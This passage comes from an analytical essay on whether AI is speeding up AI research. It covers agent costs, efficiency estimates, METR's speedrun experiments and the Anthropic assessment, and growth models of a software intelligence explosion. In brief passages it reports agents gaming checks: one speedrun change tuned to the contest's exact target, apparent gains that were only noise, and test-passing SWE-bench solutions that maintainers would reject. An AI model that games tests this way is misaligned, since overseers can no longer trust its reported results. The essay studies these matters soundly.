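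That is 14 times the 10,000 researchers in the earlier example of an AI workforce. If agent capacity grew 4.6-fold again over the next year, the same assumptions would give 644,000 researchers, even if the model did not improve. Growth in raw computing power alone would give 364,000.

The last assumption matters most, and it is a guess. If an agent's hour were worth only 1/200 of a researcher's, the total would be 7,000. Hours may also be the wrong measure. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel would make AI dramatically more capable.

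### Checking, failures and work AI can't do

None of these prices includes the cost of checking the work. One reader of Roodman and Bye called this "the price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of passing a test. On the physics problems, Chandra and colleagues checked Astra's answers against experts' solutions, but at first they marked several correct answers wrong because the experts had made subtle mistakes. In real research there would be no solution to compare with. If a physicist spent an hour checking each answer at $50 an hour, the checking would cost 20 times as much as the calculation.

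Checking costs far less when a computer can do it. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of OpenAI's mathematics papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Without such code, mistakes can go unnoticed. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the manuscripts a day after posting them.

There is also a lot of work that AI still can't do reliably. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 98% of the physics problems.

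These failures greatly reduce the savings. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project and an agent's attempt costs $20, which is 96% less, but checking the result costs another $50. A client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if it fails will pay, on average, $70 plus $500 times the chance of failure. At a success rate of 41.3%, that comes to about $364, a saving of 27%. At 21% the saving is 7%, and at 2.5% the client would pay more than if they had hired the freelancer straight away.

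Some kinds of work are hard to test. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists also have to decide which problems are interesting and, when a problem proves too hard, find an easier one that is equally interesting. They report from experience, not measurement, that current agents do both badly. An AI that did research on AI would need the same skills.

Failed attempts could also make agents more expensive than people on long tasks. Ord has suggested that an agent's chance of success may have a half-life, halving with each fixed increase in task length. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Suppose the agent costs $5 for each hour of human work it attempts, and a person charges $50 an hour. An eight-hour task would cost the agent $40 per attempt and take 16 attempts on average, for a total of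 $640, while a person would charge $400. A 16-hour task would take 256 attempts on average and cost more than $20,000, compared with $800 for a person.

In this model, making the agent ten times cheaper would reduce the cost of the 16-hour task to about $2,000, while doubling the half-life to four hours would reduce it to $1,280. The model assumes that an agent starts over after every failure, so agents that notice and fix their own mistakes would do much better.

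## How fast AI software gets more efficient, and how much of that is AI's doing

Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower the price of AI work, so we can't tell from prices alone how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising. The estimates come from comparing models that differ in many ways, because nobody retrains the same model every year to measure the change.

Ho and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 200 language models, dating from 2012 to 2023, to fit a formula that estimates how well a model predicts text, given its size, training data and year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means models became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is five to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times.

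Newer estimates are higher. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the rate at 3.5 times a year, and Ho (2026) at about ten. These differences compound. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today and chip prices stay the same. In three years, training an equally good model would cost $3.7 million if efficiency triples every year, $2.3 million if it grows 3.5 times a year, and $100,000 if it grows ten times a year.

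### What the estimates count

Much of the spread in the estimates probably comes from the choice of target. Predicting ordinary text is a narrow target. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, for example on mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. This can greatly improve the model's test scores without making it better at predicting text, so estimates based on test scores tend to be higher. Some of that extra progress is real, but some isn't, because developers may train their models for well-known tests and the questions sometimes leak into the training data.

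The size of the gain also depends on whether researchers count operations or time. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 since 2019 is in training time on fixed chips. Parker Whitfill's version of the calculation, which gives 707, includes number formats that chips handle faster and code that keeps processors busier. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach have each estimated that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or between 27 and 41 over seven years. The rest of the 700-fold gain came from doing the operations faster. Such gains have the same limit as gains from using the idle chip capacity that Dan Fu described.

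A third difference is between catching up and moving ahead. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the small AI company Magic describes matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. The run cost around $0.5 million and used half as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A second run, ten times larger, cost about $4 million and produced a model that predicted text better than any public base model. Magic calculates that the usual open methods would have cost more than $100 million to do the same. So the best open models were still far from the limits of efficiency. But these results don't give a yearly rate of improvement, and the largest developers may have found similar methods without publishing them.

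Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models learned from whatever people had posted on the internet, including many forum arguments. If a developer replaces some of this with worked proofs by mathematicians, the model learns more from each operation. The estimates would show a gain in efficiency even though the learning algorithm had not changed.

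If Millidge is right, part of the recent gain may be hard to repeat. A developer can replace poor text with expert text only once, and expert text is expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that the leading companies spend billions of dollars on material written by people. But AI can also produce data. Dettmers's team trained its coding agent on examples written by a larger model, and a model can generate its own practice material where a computer can check the answers. Progress in data could therefore be part of a self-improvement loop, though it would work best in fields like mathematics and programming.

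### Improvements found by AI agents

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is an early case of AI improving AI software. Language models propose changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the models build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve made one component of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because the component took up about a twentieth of the training time.

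A single success like this is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed or what people would have achieved with the same effort. The NanoGPT speedrun is a better comparison. It is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of text prediction as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants can change nearly anything about the training method. Each new record builds on the last, and anyone can read the code.

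Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. That is about 6.5-fold a year, much faster than most estimates for the field as a whole. METR, with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sorted the records by where the ideas came from and how deep they were. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries sped training up 6.7-fold, ideas they adapted from elsewhere sped it up threefold, and ideas they invented during the contest sped it up 1.6-fold.

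The inventions alone account for a gain of about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the contest's gains came from applying what researchers elsewhere already knew, especially in the first 20 records. About a third of the later records used new ideas. Developers of large Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since used one of the inventions, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. Some tricks from a small contest won't work at that scale, and some efficiency gains appear only in large models.

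The official history credits AI agents with a share in four of the 77 records. Specialist teams built all four agents. Their contributions included faster code for moving numbers in and out of memory and better coordination between chips. One agent, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no person had spotted. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but most recent human records were not deep either, and four cases are too few to show a difference. Each of the four records is also credited to a person, so nobody outside the teams knows how much the agents did alone.

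### Agents and people on the same budget

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare how much progress agents and human researchers make for the same money. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the two make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people only on budgets below this. The idea assumes that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, while people keep finding more.

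To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. These took around 140 hours and produced a total speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a Claude model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own figures, so METR scaled its estimates up and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

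This number is rough. It leaves out most of the thinking behind the papers that contributors borrowed from, and one contributor recalled spending 20 hours on dead ends around a single improvement. The researchers also counted only labour, because the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

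METR then ran six agents, each using a different model, starting from the March 2026 record. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend about $10,000 over five days on running its model and on experiments. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast only by chance. To correct for this, METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times.

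The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, were noise and disappeared in the reruns. The other four models made real progress, with expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR estimates that people would have gained 4% for $10,000.

The contest's maintainer reviewed these two models' changes and would have accepted those that produced 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's new way of loading data the "coolest one". One rejected change stopped part of the network from learning just before it reached the contest's target, which saved time but depended on that exact target. Most of the agents' ideas were small adjustments to settings.

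In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, and METR thinks its agents ran many more than they needed. If experiments took 80% of the $10,000 that Opus 4.8 spent, its thinking cost about $2,000, while people would have charged $3,750 for the same 1.5%. But the agents' progress had slowed so much by the end that METR didn't expect lower costs to raise the final speed-up.

In mid-2026, agents working alone could produce the equivalent of one or two human contributions to a contest on which people had already spent about 1,650 hours. A year earlier they could do nothing useful. Stronger models have come out since, and METR did not test people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens.

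### What the companies report about their own research

AI companies see much more of this joint work than outsiders do, but their figures are hard to turn into a rate of progress. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a short research update in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

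The result depends heavily on how much of research is coding. In a common economic model, if coding has a share *s* in research output, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8<sup>*s*</sup>. Output doubles if the share is one third, but rises by only 23% if it is one tenth. The extra code may also be worth less than the old code. METR found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests.

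Anthropic also surveyed staff about its Mythos Preview model. On average, they estimated that it made them around four times as productive, but only four of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three more months of work on the surrounding software. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, partly because they use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

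OpenAI has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference, which means running coding agents for its own staff. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The rise is strong evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful enough to give them chips it could have used for experiments. It is much weaker evidence of how many useful discoveries the agents produce.

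OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a fuller account published in November 2026, covers agents' usage, code and experiments, and describes their performance as uneven. Naam used its data to criticise popular forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Analysts often use a model's benchmark scores to estimate the longest task it can complete 80% of the time. Naam calculated that these estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks agents manage at that rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which usually come with clear instructions and a way to check the result. Agents can still speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks, but somebody has to divide up the work and combine the results.

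### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides some of the best public evidence on training methods. Published on 22 November, it proposes a common yardstick for AI developers and reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the resulting model is called a base model.

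*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers calculate a base model's loss, also called log-perplexity. They give the model text it has not seen, record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code.

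The table uses values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each into a typical probability.

| Point on the scale | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

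The steps look small, but every token counts, and the remaining mistakes are the hardest to remove.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

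A scaling law shows how unusual this is. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss was proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is training compute. Under that law, lowering a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 takes 1.6 times as much effective compute, but lowering it by 0.156 takes 45 times as much. The law came from smaller models and other kinds of text, so these numbers are only illustrative. But unless the measurements are misleading, something clearly changed at OpenAI in 2026.

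OpenAI's graph may misrepresent efficiency gains to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat. Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small. Because that sample is code, OpenAI could also have lowered the loss by putting more code into the training data. Raschka points out that choosing how much code to include is a typical part of pretraining. Adding code would make a model better at code without making its training more efficient in general.

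### Faster research or a backlog

If the break is real, it could mean AI has begun to speed up research on pretraining. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, not just from having more of it. The timing also fits, since agents became much more useful to researchers around the start of 2026. But a graph of loss over time doesn't show why the loss fell.

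gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a user of LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. According to this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, although its researchers kept finding better methods. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, trained a model code-named Spud, and applied all the stored-up improvements at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described that model as the product of two years of research. OpenAI also had many more chips by then than it had been using for pretraining, so it could follow Spud with a series of larger runs. The largest runs take about three or four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

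gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks it is the explanation to beat and that METR should have included it. The data give it some support. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as that model more than a year afterwards. Part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore regained ground that OpenAI had already reached by brute size.

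The average over the whole period is also unremarkable. Under the same scaling law, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. Over roughly three and a half years, that is a factor of 2.8 a year, including any increase from larger training runs. A few slow years followed by a very fast one would produce this pattern without any help from AI.

I think the backlog explains more of the break than AI does, but coding agents may well have helped OpenAI's engineers fix the pretraining problems and apply the new methods sooner. To separate the causes, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used, and Raschka would like to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis. A backlog runs out, so if the loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027, the backlog explanation will become much less plausible. Pachocki expects no slowdown, and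 thinks there could conceivably be a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Anthropic soon published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now the company's chief science officer, shows that its models' loss has also fallen over time. But loss values from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text differently and learn from different data.

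*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and often considerably fewer. An Anthropic researcher confirmed that this includes the second stage of training. GPT-4 took about 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023 by Cannell's estimate, so many of the Claude models released in 2026 used at most ten times as much. They can do far more than GPT-4 could, so most of the difference must come from better methods and data. A commenter added that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's models but not necessarily the largest, such as Mythos and Fable.

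### Why other measures show a different pattern

No measure of what models can do shows a sevenfold break in February 2026, mainly because pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with nearly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o has a capability score of 127, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, has 149. Abilities therefore kept rising through the years when OpenAI's loss was flat, and a faster fall in loss added to an already steep trend.

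Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this hidden progress for open-weight models that reason before answering. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Among models whose base models had the same loss, the score rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, progress would continue at about half its pace even if pretraining stopped improving. The figure may differ for the leading companies, since they do much more reinforcement learning than most open-weight developers.

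Capability measures did speed up, but earlier and by less. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused reinforcement learning on tasks with such limits, which suggests that part of the acceleration depends on the kind of task.

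Tests may also miss a break in 2026 because the best models have become too good for them. If a model completes nearly every task, a better one can't score much higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

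The most direct attempt to work out AI's share is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which evaluators had access to internal data and interviewed staff. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on the company's own version of the capabilities index. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

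The result relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Data from the public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Readers can't check the rest of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even with full access, researchers at METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain how to interpret much of it.

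The estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration is open to a specific objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's figure of 80% for AI's share. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing. Some of the faster progress would then come from the chips. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

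progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

A company would need 3.5 times as much labour to double progress through labour alone. If research compute grows at the same rate as labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% would reduce AI's share to about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

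Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that because Anthropic's progress sped up while growth in its training compute did not, better research labour must have made a real difference, unless another input, such as hiring or experimental compute, also grew faster. Tadepalli argues that experimental compute probably grew faster, but bases this mostly on the company's incentives rather than on its spending figures. Davidson also notes that METR thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, though the details are redacted.

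Both accept that AI already contributes to progress, but they disagree about how much. If the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If AI caused 44% of the increase, the figure is about 1.4.

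## Whether each efficiency gain pays for the next

If AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.4 or 1.8 times as fast, that could be a one-off gain or the start of progress that keeps accelerating by itself. A more efficient AI lets its developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, which could speed up the next improvement. But researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last.

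Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. The table shows what happens if each further doubling takes 3 times or 1.5 times as many papers as the one before.

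| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if they triple | Months | Papers needed if they grow by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, it takes 50% longer, and progress keeps slowing. If it needs one and a half times as many, it takes 25% less time, and all the doublings together take eight months. Taken literally, the model implies infinite efficiency by then, so some limit it leaves out would have to stop the process earlier. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, progress would continue at a steady rate.

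### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced a standard equation for this problem in 1995, to explain how new ideas make whole economies grow. Applied to AI software, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are in general.

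The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort and the difficulty of coordinating large groups. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed staff would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

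With a fixed staff, then, growth always slows down. Jones's explanation for why economies had kept growing anyway was that the number of researchers had kept rising. AI could supply the extra researchers itself. Once machines do all the research, labour is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, *L* = *CA*, and putting this into the equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

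Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage rate of growth:

growth rate = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

If the stock of chips is fixed, efficiency is the only quantity on the right-hand side that changes. As efficiency improves, the growth rate rises if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1, and falls if they are less than 1. A developer with twice as many chips would progress faster throughout, but in this model the extra chips don't affect whether progress accelerates.

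Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His *r* also has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2, while Ord's *r* is 1.1.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

| *r* | λ | First doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Eleventh doubling |
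|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 6 months | 3.7 years | 3 months |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 6 months | 7 years | 12 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The next ten would take less than two years if *r* were 1.2, but 14 years if it were 0.8. Small differences in *r* therefore have large effects in the long run but are hard to detect at the start, when each doubling takes only about 7% more or less time than the one before.

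Progress can also be very fast for a while even as it slows. Forethought considers a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

### What researchers have estimated

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, because human labour enters the equation in the same way as AI labour. When efficiency and the number of researchers both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

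*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews the methods for doing this and warns that the difficulties can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares that paper's result for computer chess with others, including Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 figures for language models and image recognition. The table combines these results with Epoch AI results that Forethought cites.

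| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition, earlier analysis | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 | not given |

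Most of the central estimates are above 1, including the one for language models, which is the most relevant. But three of the four ranges include values both above and below 1, and the results depend heavily on the choice of data. Research staff at the leading companies have grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, *r* is 0.5 if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, 1.4 if it grows 3.5-fold, and 2.6 if it grows tenfold. Researchers have published all three efficiency growth rates for language models.

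The measure of effort is uncertain too. The earlier image-recognition analysis counted researchers in the field, but their average skill may have changed. The number of chips also grew during those years. If the additional chips contributed to the discoveries, these figures overstate what researchers achieved alone.

Eth and Davidson adjusted these results upward because the studies mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining and new abilities that don't show up as lower compute requirements. Their best guess was that *r* is between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stops growing. They expect *r* to fall as software approaches its limits, and it must reach zero once no improvement is possible.

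### How large the speed-up could be

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, but the acceleration may be slow or brief. Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a simulation to estimate its speed and duration in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
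|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining as well | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, which offer new easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate depends more on the adjustments than on the original measurement. The first adjustment doubles the estimate, based on factors of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the estimate would be about 0.86 before the last deduction, so progress would slow down. Forethought also gives an estimate of 1 to 2 for running costs alone, without the deductions for fixed hardware.

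The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and the number of experiments they can run doesn't grow with the workforce. Surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

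They concluded that there was about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of overall AI progress, at the recent pace, into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They assumed that software has caused half of overall progress, so three years of overall progress would require six years of software progress.

At the median, the initial jump in speed accounts for most of this result. If software progress is eight times as fast, one year produces eight years of software progress, which counts as four years of overall progress. That passes the three-year mark even without feedback from later improvements. With the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last. At that rate, the pace would double only after 20 doublings, and *r* falls throughout. The chance of a much larger explosion comes mainly from cases where returns are high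 and limits are distant.

So even people who doubt that *r* is above 1 could accept much of the forecast. To reject it, they would have to dispute the eightfold jump, which Davidson and Houlden based largely on surveys and judgement.

### Cheaper labour and a wider range of tasks

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

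Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Gains in efficiency let AI do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, while gains in capability increase the share of tasks it can do. People have to do the remaining tasks, and research needs all the tasks to some extent.

Efficiency can't sustain an explosion without capability because the tasks that only people can do eventually hold everything up. With a fixed human staff *L*, and with only a share *h* of tasks left for people, the most research that unlimited AI labour could support is:

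*L* / *h*<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, even free and unlimited AI labour makes research at most about six times as productive. If σ is zero, so that research needs every task in fixed proportions, the same labour at most doubles productivity.

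Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason, which is that the supply of chips limits the amount of AI labour. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips for AI labour equal to another 100. If the AI learns to do more of the tasks but needs just as much computation to do the same amount of work, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, and its total labour cannot exceed that of 200 researchers.

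An explosion in this model requires improvements in both efficiency and capability to outpace the growing difficulty of research, so the returns to each must be greater than 1. When cumulative research effort doubles, the returns to efficiency are the number of times AI labour doubles, and the returns to capability are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles.

Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. The estimate combines four sources, the most relevant of which is the fall in the compute that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of better chips, that fall is 3.2-fold a year. Research staff grew by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives returns of 1.07.

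Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to measure capability because there is no complete list of AI research tasks that would show how many AI can do. The calculation has four steps.

1. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 131 days.
2. Better software, as opposed to more compute, accounts for about 46% of that growth.
3. METR's tasks vary in length in such a way that each doubling of the horizon brings about 60% of the remaining work within AI's reach. If people had to do 50% of the work, two doublings would reduce this to 20% and then 8%.
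4. Dividing the resulting rate by the growth in research staff, and allowing for substitution between tasks, gives returns of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
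| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability in the simulations was only 2.01, because two of the inputs have ranges that lie mostly below their central values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and some of the data cover different periods. For example, the efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figure starts in late 2022.

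The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

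The sources disagree most about that rate. One of the four counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of computing, and estimates that they grow by about 9% a year. Using that estimate alone would give returns of about 0.1. This low figure deserves some weight when the supply of chips is fixed, because a developer that can't build larger systems can't benefit from methods that work only on them.

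The capability estimate is probably too high. Ord points out that an AI could have an infinite time horizon if it were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. In Tadepalli's calculation, an infinite horizon would mean that AI could do all AI research. Naam found that agents handle much shorter tasks inside companies than on benchmarks, but this doesn't affect the result if the gap stays the same, because horizons would still grow at the same rate. Even so, the returns on capability would have to be about 70% lower to fall below 1, while the returns on efficiency would have to be only 7% lower.

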